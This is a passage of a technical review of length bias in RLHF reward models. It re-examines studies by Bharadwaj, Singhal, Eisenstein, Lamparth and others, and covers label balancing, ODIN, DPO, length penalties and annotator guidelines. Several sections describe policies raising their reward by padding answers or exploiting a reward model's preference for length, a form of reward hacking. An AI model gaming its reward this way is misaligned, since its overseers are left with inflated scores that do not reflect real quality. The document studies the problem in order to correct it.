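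The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a site for online studies. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Each person could declare a tie and had to explain their choice in writing. The researchers set the pay by assuming that each pair would take about four minutes.

The researchers did the same for four other features: list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Each feature had its own 100 pairs. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were too technical for most people.

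GPT-4o didn't always follow the instruction to change nothing else. In the paper's example of a length pair, the short version says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging, cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and a drop in cortisol in one clumsy sentence, which makes it more informative but much harder to read. People may have rejected versions like this for their style, while the reward models may have scored them higher for the extra facts.

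### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues used two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the longer version gets the higher score

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of people favour different versions

A reward model can favour the longer version as often as people do and still disagree with them about every pair. If both favour the longer version in half the pairs, but never in the same ones, their skews are equal and miscalibration is 100%.

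Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features. For length, it must have been at least 26%, because the two skews differ by that much, and the figures for the other features imply that it was below 44%. The researchers also tested three LLM judges, which disagreed with people most about length and vagueness.

The paper's best-known figures are two correlations, −0.12 between the features and people's choices and +0.36 between the features and the reward models' choices. Both are averages over all five features, including list formatting, so neither is specific to length. The reward models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people liked lists about as much. The paper's description of the features as nearly three times as predictive for reward models as for people compares only the sizes of the two correlations, which have opposite signs.

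The researchers plotted the correlations for length but did not print their values. We can estimate a rough equivalent from the skews. If each answer counts only as the longer or the shorter one, and the order is random, the correlation between being longer and winning is 2 × skew − 1, which is −0.33 for people and +0.20 for the reward models. The researchers' own values will differ because they measured length in tokens.

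### How firm the human figure is

The percentages match 30 of 89 pairs for people and 214 of 356 for the four reward models together, so the researchers seem to have left out the 11 pairs in which people tied or split three ways. With 89 pairs, the true figure could be from about 25% to 44% for people and from about 50% to 70% for the reward models. It is fairly safe to say that most people leaned towards the shorter version. The reward models may have leaned towards the longer one or hardly leaned at all.

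The annotators often disagreed about length. The paper's agreement rate of 71.9% implies that all three chose the same version in only 14 of the 89 pairs, whereas random choices would have produced about 22 unanimous pairs. Miscalibration is therefore hard to interpret for length. Even a reward model that always scored the shorter version higher would conflict with the majority in 33.7% of pairs.

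Taking the majority vote also exaggerates how much people disliked the longer versions. In 75 of the 89 pairs, one of the three people dissented. If none of the dissenters declared a tie, the longer version won between 39% and 50% of the individual votes, though it won the majority in only 33.7% of the pairs.

Skew exaggerates slight preferences in reward models too, because it counts only which version scores higher, not by how much. Comparing the models' predicted choice rates with people's individual votes might give a gap much smaller than 26 points. The gap probably wouldn't disappear, because a reward model that predicted these votes well would normally score the shorter version higher in most pairs.

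The task may also have made people less likely than ordinary annotators to favour longer answers. They had to justify each choice, which makes it harder to skim two answers and pick the longer one. The questions were also one sentence long, which may suit short answers. By contrast, the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* compared long legal documents quickly and chose the longer one more than half the time.

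### Who labelled the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the reward models turned slight imbalances in their training labels into strong ones. All four models learned from the Skywork collection, so the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from it. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon. The researchers treat these labels as human choices.

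Most of them weren't. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list who or what labelled each part of the collection:

| Part of the collection | Pairs | Share | Who or what chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | People, with a fixed rule |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 72.6% | ArmoRM, another reward model |

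The 17% human share overstates the role of human preferences. For WildGuardMix, Liu and colleagues applied a rule that favored refusals for harmful requests and compliant answers for the rest. Only HelpSteer2 reflects people's views of which answer was more helpful, since annotators scored each answer for helpfulness and the higher-scoring one became the chosen answer. The four reward models were trained on version 0.2 of the collection, whose make-up may differ somewhat from these counts.

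For the Magpie pairs, ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected answers. The four reward models were therefore learning mainly to reproduce ArmoRM's scores. If ArmoRM scores longer answers higher, they could have learned that preference from it without exaggerating anything in human labels. Liu and colleagues had already noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model above answers from much larger ones, and they corrected for this by hand.

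The training labels may not have contained much of a preference for longer answers for the reward models to exaggerate. Bharadwaj and colleagues say length correlates about equally with the training labels and with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter version. The training collection also includes OffsetBias, a dataset designed partly to stop reward models favouring long answers. Its rejected answers look well written but contain specific errors.

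The Prolific participants who judged the rewritten pairs also did not label any of the training data. Even if humans had provided every training label, a gap between the reward models and the participants could simply reflect a difference between the participants and the people who labelled the data.

### Adding pairs in which the longer answer loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with extra training data. For length, they had GPT-4o lengthen the rejected answers in about 1,000 training pairs. They added new pairs in which the original chosen answer was preferred to the lengthened rejected one, and trained the reward models further.

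Afterwards, the reward models scored the longer version higher about 45% of the time, down from 60.1% (the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 0.7 to 29.7 points). Miscalibration fell by only 3.4 points, and the interval for that change includes a rise of 11 points. The reward models came closer to people's overall rate without clearly getting better at predicting which long versions people would reject. People agreed so little about individual pairs that there may not have been much for the models to learn.

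Training on length, jargon and vagueness together gave almost the same result for length. It lowered the score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by about 0.9%.

The new pairs don't isolate length very well. The chosen answer was already supposed to be better than the rejected one before GPT-4o lengthened it, so a reward model could often get the new pair right without changing how it treats length. Pairing each chosen answer with a padded copy of itself would target length more directly. Training also had a 512-token limit, while answers in the collection average 527 tokens, so the limit may have cut off the ends of many lengthened answers.

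A reward model that learns from these pairs may also start to penalise useful length. The researchers checked the corrected models on the rewritten pairs and on RewardBench, but Lamparth and colleagues prove that no check of this kind is enough to show that a correction works. On a fixed set of answers, a correction that works can produce exactly the same scores as one that shifts the bias to another feature or penalises length too heavily. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

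However, a policy trained against the corrected reward model will write answers unlike those in the test. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to fix such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to show that the fix had worked. They recommend using the corrected model to select answers from, or to train, at least two different policies, and then checking whether the answers' confidence and sycophancy have changed along with their length.

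### Newer reward models and wordy maths answers

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models using correctness as the standard instead of human choices. They had a small Llama model solve school maths problems 100 times each, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. These averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model rewrote each correct solution at two to three times the length, averaging 477 words. They then counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

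| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Wordy correct answer wins | Score–length correlation on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but usually gave the wordy solution a higher score. The four newer models were much better at recognising correct solutions, but all four did worse when the correct solution was wordy. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection and attribute it to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for wordiness.

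The small Llama model may have introduced errors or muddled the explanations when it expanded the solutions, so some of the penalty may have been justified. No people judged these answers, so the test can't show whether the newer models penalise wordiness more than people would. Readers who want a sum solved may also dislike a 477-word answer. But few would prefer a shorter answer they knew was wrong, so the lower win rates are a fault by most standards.

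In the last column, the newer models gave higher scores to longer answers on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, which seems to contradict the maths results. But these correlations pool answers to different prompts, and some prompts may lead to answers that are both longer and better. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to each prompt in a set of general requests, the average absolute correlation within a prompt was only 0.10. The two tests also use different answers, so pooling may not explain the whole difference.

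They also tried to remove the length bias without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal state, before producing a score. The researchers averaged these states for wordy correct solutions and for concise ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction, p. They then removed that direction from every state:

corrected state = state − (state · p) × p

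After the correction for wordiness bias, DeBERTa's win rate for wordy solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its rate for concise ones, while the AllenAI model's rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. The same method therefore reduced a preference for wordiness in one model and a penalty on it in the other. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed (70.1% before, 69.3% after).

After the correction, DeBERTa's pooled correlation on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. AllenAI's rose from 0.37 to 0.44, as expected after removing a penalty on long answers. On the general requests, with a direction recalculated from similar answers, AllenAI's average within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Whether the correction reduced or increased length bias in the AllenAI model therefore depends on which test one relies on.

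### One reward model, three readings

In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) also used the Skywork V2 model based on Llama 8B, in their case to build a training set of difficult prompts. GPT-4o wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. The researchers then checked 5,000 prompts, with five answers each, for length bias.

The chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, averaging 5,343 characters against 4,969. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, and the longest answer got the top score for 30.8% of prompts. Yin and colleagues conclude that length wasn't the main influence on the scores. That seems right, since a correlation of 0.31 means that length accounts for about a tenth of the variation. But the longest answer still got the top score about one and a half times as often as the 20% expected by chance with five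 answers per prompt.

No people judged these answers, so we can't tell how much of the correlation is bias. Longer answers to expert-level prompts may well cover more. The researchers call 0.31 a global correlation, which suggests that it also pools answers to different prompts. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, so their lengths may not have varied enough to show how the reward model would score a much longer one.

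The same reward model's scores have a correlation with length of 0.31 on GPT-4o's answers to hard prompts and 0.27 on RewardBench 2, yet its success rate on maths problems is lower when the correct solution is wordy. These results needn't conflict, because a reward model could score longer answers higher when the extra length usually adds content and lower when it only spells out a simple calculation. A single figure for length bias wouldn't show this difference.

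### Where the gap could have arisen

Bharadwaj and colleagues had reward models score fixed answers, with no policy training against them. The models favoured longer versions more often than people did. Optimisation can't explain this difference, but a policy trained against these models could exploit their preference for length.

The Prolific participants tended to favour the shorter version and the reward models the longer one, so "amplification" may be the wrong word. If the participants had the same tastes as whoever labelled the training data, fitting the reward models would have created a preference for length, not strengthened one. That could happen if the models learned to use length as a stand-in for completeness or as a shortcut.

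ArmoRM's labels are at least as plausible a source of the four reward models' length bias. ArmoRM labelled nearly three quarters of the training pairs, and nobody compared its choices with people's on the rewritten answers. Running it on the same 100 pairs would take little compute. If it scored the longer version higher about 60% of the time, the four reward models may simply have learned the bias from its labels.

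To tell how much of a reward model's length bias comes from its labels and how much from its training, researchers would need to train a new reward model only on human choices, then have the same annotators judge padded and unpadded versions of new answers. HelpSteer2 would be a natural dataset to start with, but its 7,221 pairs may be too few to train a good reward model, and a poor one may rely more on length simply because it can't measure quality.

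## Training experiments that change the labels, the reward model or the optimiser

Changing one stage of training at a time can show which stage makes a chatbot's answers longer. The experiments so far suggest that the labels largely determine whether answers get longer or shorter, while the reward model and the optimiser strongly affect the size of the change. Reward models trained on the same human choices, and about equally good at predicting them, have differed widely in how closely their scores follow answer length.

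### Higher scores from longer answers

In the founding study, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train Llama-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, on three collections of preference pairs. WebGPT records annotators' choices between answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. RLCD has no human labels. A language model wrote both answers in each pair, and the one written under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" counts as the worse answer.

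| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Annotators | Upvotes | Instructions to a model |
| Longer-answer rate | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Reward–length correlation, within prompts | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before PPO | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average answer after PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
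| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Of the three data sets, the preference for longer answers is weakest in WebGPT, but the reward model trained on it has the strongest correlation with length and the lowest accuracy. This fits the idea that a reward model uses length as a stand-in for quality it can't detect, though three data sets are too few to establish a pattern.

The researchers calculated the last row by sorting answers from before and after PPO by length into 20-token bands and comparing the scores within each band. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average score by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

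The 2% is a rough figure, because few answers after PPO were as short as those before it. A run with a stronger KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, gave 15%. Stack's 53% probably understates the effect of length. Answers were limited to 256 tokens and the original model's were already near that limit, so the policy had little room to raise its reward by writing longer ones.

The comparison also counts useful content as length if it makes an answer longer. One of the paper's examples is a question about which mixture a magnet will separate. The original model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added a long paragraph about why a magnet can't sort glass, cups, sand or salt. Comparing answers of equal length can't show how much of the new answer's higher score came from the correction and how much came from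 the padding.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length for WebGPT was 156 tokens. Regardless of content, an answer of that length received a reward of 1 and one half as long received 0.5. For comparison, the researchers also had the original model write eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest.

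They tested the results on 500 prompts per data set, using simulated annotators built from OpenAI models of the time. The table shows how often these annotators preferred each method's answers to the original model's, with average lengths in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118 tokens) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
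| Length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167 tokens) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141 tokens) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the length formula did as well as the reward models. The judges may have favoured longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers was longer than the length formula's average answer and did clearly worse.

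Training for length must therefore have changed the answers in other ways. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the policy learned to write more descriptive text instead. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew longer but won less often. Length can apparently be a useful training target when something else prevents padding.

The WebGPT results also suggest that the reward model favoured length too strongly. The policy trained with it wrote answers almost twice as long as those of the length-only policy, but had about the same win rate.

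### Removing the lean from the labels

If the reward model's length bias comes from labels that favour longer answers, balancing the labels should remove it. Singhal and colleagues balanced each data set by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers, in bands of ten tokens. For example, if the chosen answer was about 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would discard 100 of the 300. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B, a chatbot derived from Llama 2.

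| Data and model | Accuracy | Reward–length correlation | Policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, Llama-7B | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 | No result given |
| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B (Bu and colleagues) | 62.2% → 59.1% | 0.51 → −0.11 | 261 → 125 tokens |
| Stack, Llama-7B | 70% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 | 257 → 148 tokens |
| RLCD, Llama-7B | 80% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 | 94 → 82 tokens |

On WebGPT, balancing eliminated the positive correlation in both experiments. These reward models therefore seem to have learned to favour length from the annotators' preference for longer answers, whether or not that preference was justified. In the first experiment, though, accuracy fell almost to chance, below the 55.7% achievable by always picking the longer answer. The Llama-based model had apparently learned little from the annotators' choices beyond favouring length.

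The labels did contain more than that, because Bu and colleagues' balanced model was still right 59.1% of the time. Their setup differed in other ways, but a better starting model may have learned more about quality from the same choices. If so, the reliance on length in 2023 was partly due to weak reward models.

On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation between length and reward, so a reward model can strongly favour longer answers even when its training labels don't favour them overall. This may not be a bias. A model told to write helpful answers may have included more detail, and a reward model that learned to value detail would also give longer answers higher scores. Balancing only ensures that length doesn't predict the choice on average. Because no annotators labelled RLCD, the result is better evidence of how reward models learn than of what people prefer.

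Balancing worked best on Stack. The balanced policy's answers were shorter than the original model's 203 tokens, and judges preferred them to the standard policy's 57% of the time. But the standard policy's answers averaged the maximum length, so most of them probably stopped mid-sentence. Another policy, trained on modified data, beat the standard policy 58% of the time with answers as long as the standard policy's. The balanced policy's 57% win rate is therefore weak evidence that the judges liked shorter answers.

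### Labels that favour something else

RLHF doesn't lengthen answers when the labels favour a quality that long answers don't provide. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons of which reply was less harmful. The model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, and training against it with PPO did not make answers longer. Short refusals are often the safest replies, so this result is expected if the reward model was following the labels.

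Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that training can even make answers shorter. They trained a policy to write news summaries that a factual-consistency model would score highly. That model had learned from labels about whether one text follows from another, not from people's preferences. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because making fewer claims leaves fewer chances to be wrong.

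Both results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning makes models wordy regardless of the reward. They don't show that annotators who judge helpfulness prefer padding, because helpful answers may need to be longer.

### The same choices, different reward models

Singhal and colleagues also changed what a reward model learned while keeping all the human choices. They added artificial pairs, a quarter as many as the real ones, in which an answer to the prompt is preferred to a random answer to a different prompt. These pairs train the model to score relevant answers higher, and length doesn't predict which answer is preferred in them.

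The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD. Accuracy rose slightly on WebGPT, from 61.5% to 62.5%, and did not fall on the other two datasets. The policy's answers were much shorter on WebGPT (139 tokens instead of 230), but no shorter on Stack and longer on RLCD. Much of the correlation in the original reward models was therefore unnecessary for predicting the labels, although reducing it didn't reliably shorten answers.

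The correlation also depends on the starting model. When Bu and colleagues fitted ordinary reward models to WebGPT, it was 0.51 with Vicuna-7B, 0.44 with Llama-3-8B and 0.27 with Vicuna-13B, though their accuracies were all between 62% and 65%. They also note that the problem doesn't appear with every model and data set.

Removing the easiest pairs made less difference. Because the reward models' most confident predictions tended to follow length, Singhal and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to rely on it from a small number of easy pairs. They retrained on roughly half the data, keeping the pairs on which the first model's predictions had been least confident. On WebGPT, the correlation fell only to 0.67, so the model could also learn to favour length from the harder pairs.

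### How often the longer answer scores higher

Other researchers have tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model. *ODIN* gives the model two outputs, whose sum predicts people's choices. Training pushes one output to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. Developers discard the length output before reinforcement learning. The researchers used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked.

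Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used two newer models and part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They trained a small second model to predict the reward from length alone, allowing for a curved relationship. They then trained the reward model to predict people's choices while making its scores uncorrelated with the second model's predictions. The predicted reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, or in some cases fell slightly.

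Both papers give accuracy separately for pairs in which people chose the longer answer and pairs in which they chose the shorter one. From these figures we can work out how often each reward model scored the longer answer higher. In OpenAssistant, people chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs. The ordinary reward model was right in 86.8% of those pairs and wrong in 60.7% of the others, and in both cases it scored the longer answer higher:

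0.66 × 86.8% + 0.34 × 60.7% = 78%

| Data and starting model | People chose the longer answer | Ordinary model scored it higher | Corrected model scored it higher | Accuracy, ordinary → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, Vicuna-7B (*ODIN*) | 66% | 78% | 73% | 70.1% → 69.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-7B (Zhao and colleagues) | 58% | 65% | 57% | 70.1% → 69.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Gemma2-9B (Zhao and colleagues) | 58% | 69% | 54% | 66.4% → 67.3% |

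All three ordinary models scored the longer answer higher more often than people chose it. Even a reward model that predicts people's choice rates perfectly can do this, but it would normally lose some accuracy if a correction changed which answer it scored higher. The two models trained on HH-RLHF lost almost no accuracy, and the one based on Gemma became slightly more accurate. Much of their extra preference for longer answers therefore did not help them predict people's choices, unless the correction mainly affected pairs that were nearly ties.

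*ODIN* is weaker evidence than it seems. It reports that its correction almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length while barely reducing accuracy, but the corrected model still scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, down only five percentage points. The reported correlation appears to pool answers to different prompts, so it can fall to zero even if the model still tends to give the longer of two answers to the same prompt a higher score.

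Lamparth and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they re-tested another published correction on five reward models. The average pooled correlation with length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four newer models favoured shorter answers on a set of general requests after the correction, and for three of them this negative correlation was stronger than the original positive one.

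Zhao and colleagues also directly tested how much length bias in the labels matters. They labelled the same 8,000 pairs with the ordinary and the corrected reward models, then ran DPO with identical settings on each set of labels. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones, measured against the starting model.

The Qwen policy's answers averaged 254 tokens when it was trained on labels from the ordinary reward models and 174 when it was trained on labels from the corrected ones. The Gemma policy's answers averaged 267 and 189. Judging by the test pairs, the two sets of labels probably differed by about 8 percentage points for Qwen and 15 for Gemma in how often they favoured the longer answer, yet the ordinary models' labels produced answers more than 40% longer. The labels may also have differed in other ways, but a modest preference for longer answers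 can clearly have a large effect on what a policy writes.

### Several reward models with the same error

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether averaging several reward models would cancel out their errors. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each on the same preference data. If one model favoured length by chance, averaging its scores with those of the other four should have offset the bias.

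The five reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. They still shared a bias towards length. A policy trained against their average score wrote summaries of Reddit posts that were twice as long as before, even though the chosen summaries in the human labels were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

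This makes it unlikely that the preference for length was an accident of one training run. The shared preference data are an obvious possible cause, but the experiment can't isolate their effect because the five models also shared an architecture, a source of pretraining text and a training method. Eisenstein and colleagues emphasise that optimisation pushes the policy towards answers unlike any in the preference data, and all the reward models can misjudge such answers in the same way.

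The results for lists are harder to explain by a bias in the labels. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, lists made up about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected replies, but after training they made up about half of the policy's replies. Annotators had shown no overall preference for lists, so the reward models must have associated them with something else, perhaps thoroughness. The same could happen with length.

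### Weaker and stronger optimisation

If optimisation exaggerates a small advantage for longer answers, a stronger KL penalty should keep answers shorter. Singhal and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient, λ, from 0.04 to 0.12. On WebGPT, the average answer after training fell from 230 tokens to 120, 20 more than before training. On Stack, it fell from 257 to 250, still near the length limit. On RLCD, it rose from 94 to 97, which doesn't fit the prediction. Each result seems to come from a single run, so the RLCD increase may be noise.

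On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.20 points under the strong penalty, including 0.03 among answers of similar length. Under the weak penalty, it rose by 0.82, including 0.02 among answers of similar length. The additional 0.62 points came entirely from longer answers and whatever extra content they had.

The judges preferred the longer WebGPT answers to those from the strong-penalty run 55% of the time. But two other changes kept answers short and still won almost half the time against the standard policy's 230-token answers. Rescaling the rewards using their recent average and spread gave answers of 128 tokens, which won 49% of the time. Excluding answers above a length limit from training gave answers of 127 tokens, which won 48% of the time.

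The additional 100 tokens apparently did little to improve the LLM judges' assessments. LLM judges often favour longer answers, so the standard policy's answers were quite likely longer than was helpful. The experiment did not include human judges, who could have disagreed.

Some ways of limiting length stopped the policy from learning at all. When Singhal and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward, scores did not rise on WebGPT and Stack. None of their changes to PPO kept answers as short as they were before training.

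*ODIN* tested many more settings and also found that a larger KL penalty kept answers from growing too long, but the policy's answers then did worse when GPT-4 judged them. Reusing more answers from earlier versions of the policy made long answers more likely. Training settings unrelated to annotators can therefore change how wordy a chatbot becomes.

### Longer answers without a separate reward model

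DPO provides another test because it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Singhal and colleagues ran it on their three data sets and found that answers still got longer, though by less than with PPO.

| Data | Before training | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 164 tokens | 230 tokens |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 248 tokens | 257 tokens |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 68 tokens | 94 tokens |

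Answers can therefore get longer without PPO or a separate reward model. The labels may not be solely responsible, though. DPO fits the policy to the pairs with the same Bradley–Terry formula as a reward model, so the policy can also learn to use length as a shortcut. Singhal and colleagues found that on WebGPT, the DPO policies correctly predicted which answer people had preferred 57% of the time, compared with 62% for the ordinary reward model. The smaller increase in length under DPO is also hard to interpret, because the strength of optimisation may have differed.

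Park and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* and, according to Zhao and colleagues, added a term for length to the DPO objective. Such a remedy doesn't settle whether the preference for length was justified. Lamparth and colleagues list the paper among five in which a correction for bias made answers worse in at least one setting.

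### What suppressing length removes

Bu and colleagues argue that removing the reward for length often makes answers worse, because some questions need long answers. They compared label balancing and *ODIN*'s method with their own, which adds a component that uses the prompt to set how much length should count.

All the policies started from Vicuna-7B, whose answers averaged 198 tokens. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model.

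| Reward model | Average answer | Wins against the ordinary policy | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 261 tokens | – | – |
| Balanced labels | 125 tokens | 25% | 45% |
| *ODIN*'s method | 206 tokens | 28% | 31% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 228 tokens | 37% | 28% |

Balancing made answers much shorter than the original model's, and GPT-4o usually preferred the ordinary policy. GPT-4o tends to favour longer answers, so it may have judged the 125-token answers too harshly. This bias can't explain why the prompt-dependent method, whose answers were shorter, beat the ordinary policy.

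Bu and colleagues also divided the test prompts into "length-sensitive" ones, where annotators had mostly chosen the longer answer, and "length-neutral" ones, where they had chosen the shorter. The policy trained with *ODIN*'s method lost to the ordinary policy on the length-sensitive prompts, by 40% to 26%, and beat it on the length-neutral prompts, by 30% to 22%.

These groups don't reliably show which prompts deserve long answers. The researchers sorted prompts by what annotators chose, so a prompt could count as length-sensitive because an annotator was biased or because one particular long answer was better. The samples also seem to have been small, since every percentage for the two groups is even, which would fit 50 prompts in each. If so, the 40% to 26% result is only 20 losses to 13 wins.

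Four Reddit forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, provide better evidence that the value of length depends on the question. Bu and colleagues found that the correlation between people's ratings and answer length varied from forum to forum. Their ordinary reward model relied heavily on length in all four, while the prompt-dependent one followed people's ratings more closely. A reward model is biased if it applies a preference for length to questions where people care less about it, and an average across all prompts could hide this bias.

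*ODIN* also compared answers of similar length, so that neither method could win by producing longer ones. Eight college students judged answers from policies trained with *ODIN*'s method and from policies trained with an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. They preferred the answers from *ODIN*'s method, and the advantage was larger among longer answers. This suggests that the ordinary reward model had partly trained policies to write longer answers at the expense of other improvements, and that the length penalty didn't fully recover those improvements.

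In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty on more recent models. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, using a Skywork reward model and GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. They compared four runs with no penalty, four with a penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens, and four with a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens.

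With the largest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens instead of 204. But accuracy on trivia questions that the policy had to answer in its own words fell from 56% to 41%. Its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so the policy probably hadn't lost the underlying knowledge.

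The runs without a penalty kept their original accuracy and confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models often give confident wording higher scores. A shorter response may also leave out reasoning steps that help the policy reach the right answer.

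## What annotation guidelines say about length, and whether they work

Several developers have published the instructions they gave annotators. Some told annotators to mark down rambling answers, some asked for a separate verbosity rating, and others left length to the annotator's judgement. Clear criteria probably change people's ratings, but the developers' results don't show whether such criteria reduce the preference for longer answers. None of these developers gave two groups of annotators different instructions for the same answers and compared how often each group chose the longer one.

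### What developers told annotators

OpenAI had the most direct rule about length. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Annotators judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. The guidelines gave six examples of helpfulness, including "Not giving overly long or rambling answers, or repeating information from the question".

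That wording comes from the final evaluation, when annotators graded the finished models. OpenAI revised its instructions during the project, and the annotators who labelled the training data put helpfulness first, while the final evaluators usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The training annotators may also have had different wording about length, so the rule is weak evidence about what the reward model learned from.

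Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave longer instructions for judging a model that searched the web and cited its sources. Annotators could use their own judgement but were to consider these points, roughly in order of priority:

1. whether the answer contains unsupported information
2. whether it answers the core question
3. whether it gives additional helpful information, even if this doesn't answer the question directly
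4. how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors
5. how much irrelevant information it contains (more important in extreme cases)

This order could favour longer answers. If two answers are both well supported and both answer the question, annotators credit the longer one for additional information before they penalise it for irrelevant material. Annotators chose the longer answer in slightly more than half of WebGPT pairs, and some may simply have been following the instructions.

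Anthropic gave its annotators more freedom, mostly letting them use their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). But it told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only helpful and honest answers.

In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) defined a helpful answer from ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot, as one that met every requirement of the prompt, gave accurate and valuable information, and was logical and fluent. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate verbosity separately from helpfulness.

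| Instructions | Length | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, final evaluation (Ouyang and colleagues) | Overly long or rambling answers are less helpful | Truthfulness usually outranks helpfulness |
| WebGPT, detailed version (Nakano and colleagues) | Irrelevant information usually counts last | Judge whether references support each claim |
| WebGPT, minimal version | No mention | Check unfamiliar claims with a search engine |
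| Anthropic's helpfulness data (Bai and colleagues) | Annotators use their own idea of helpfulness | Reward honesty, but little checking expected |
| ChatGLM (Hou and colleagues) | Not among the criteria described | Accuracy is part of helpfulness |
| HelpSteer2 (Wang and colleagues) | Separate verbosity rating | Rate correctness, and confidence in that rating |
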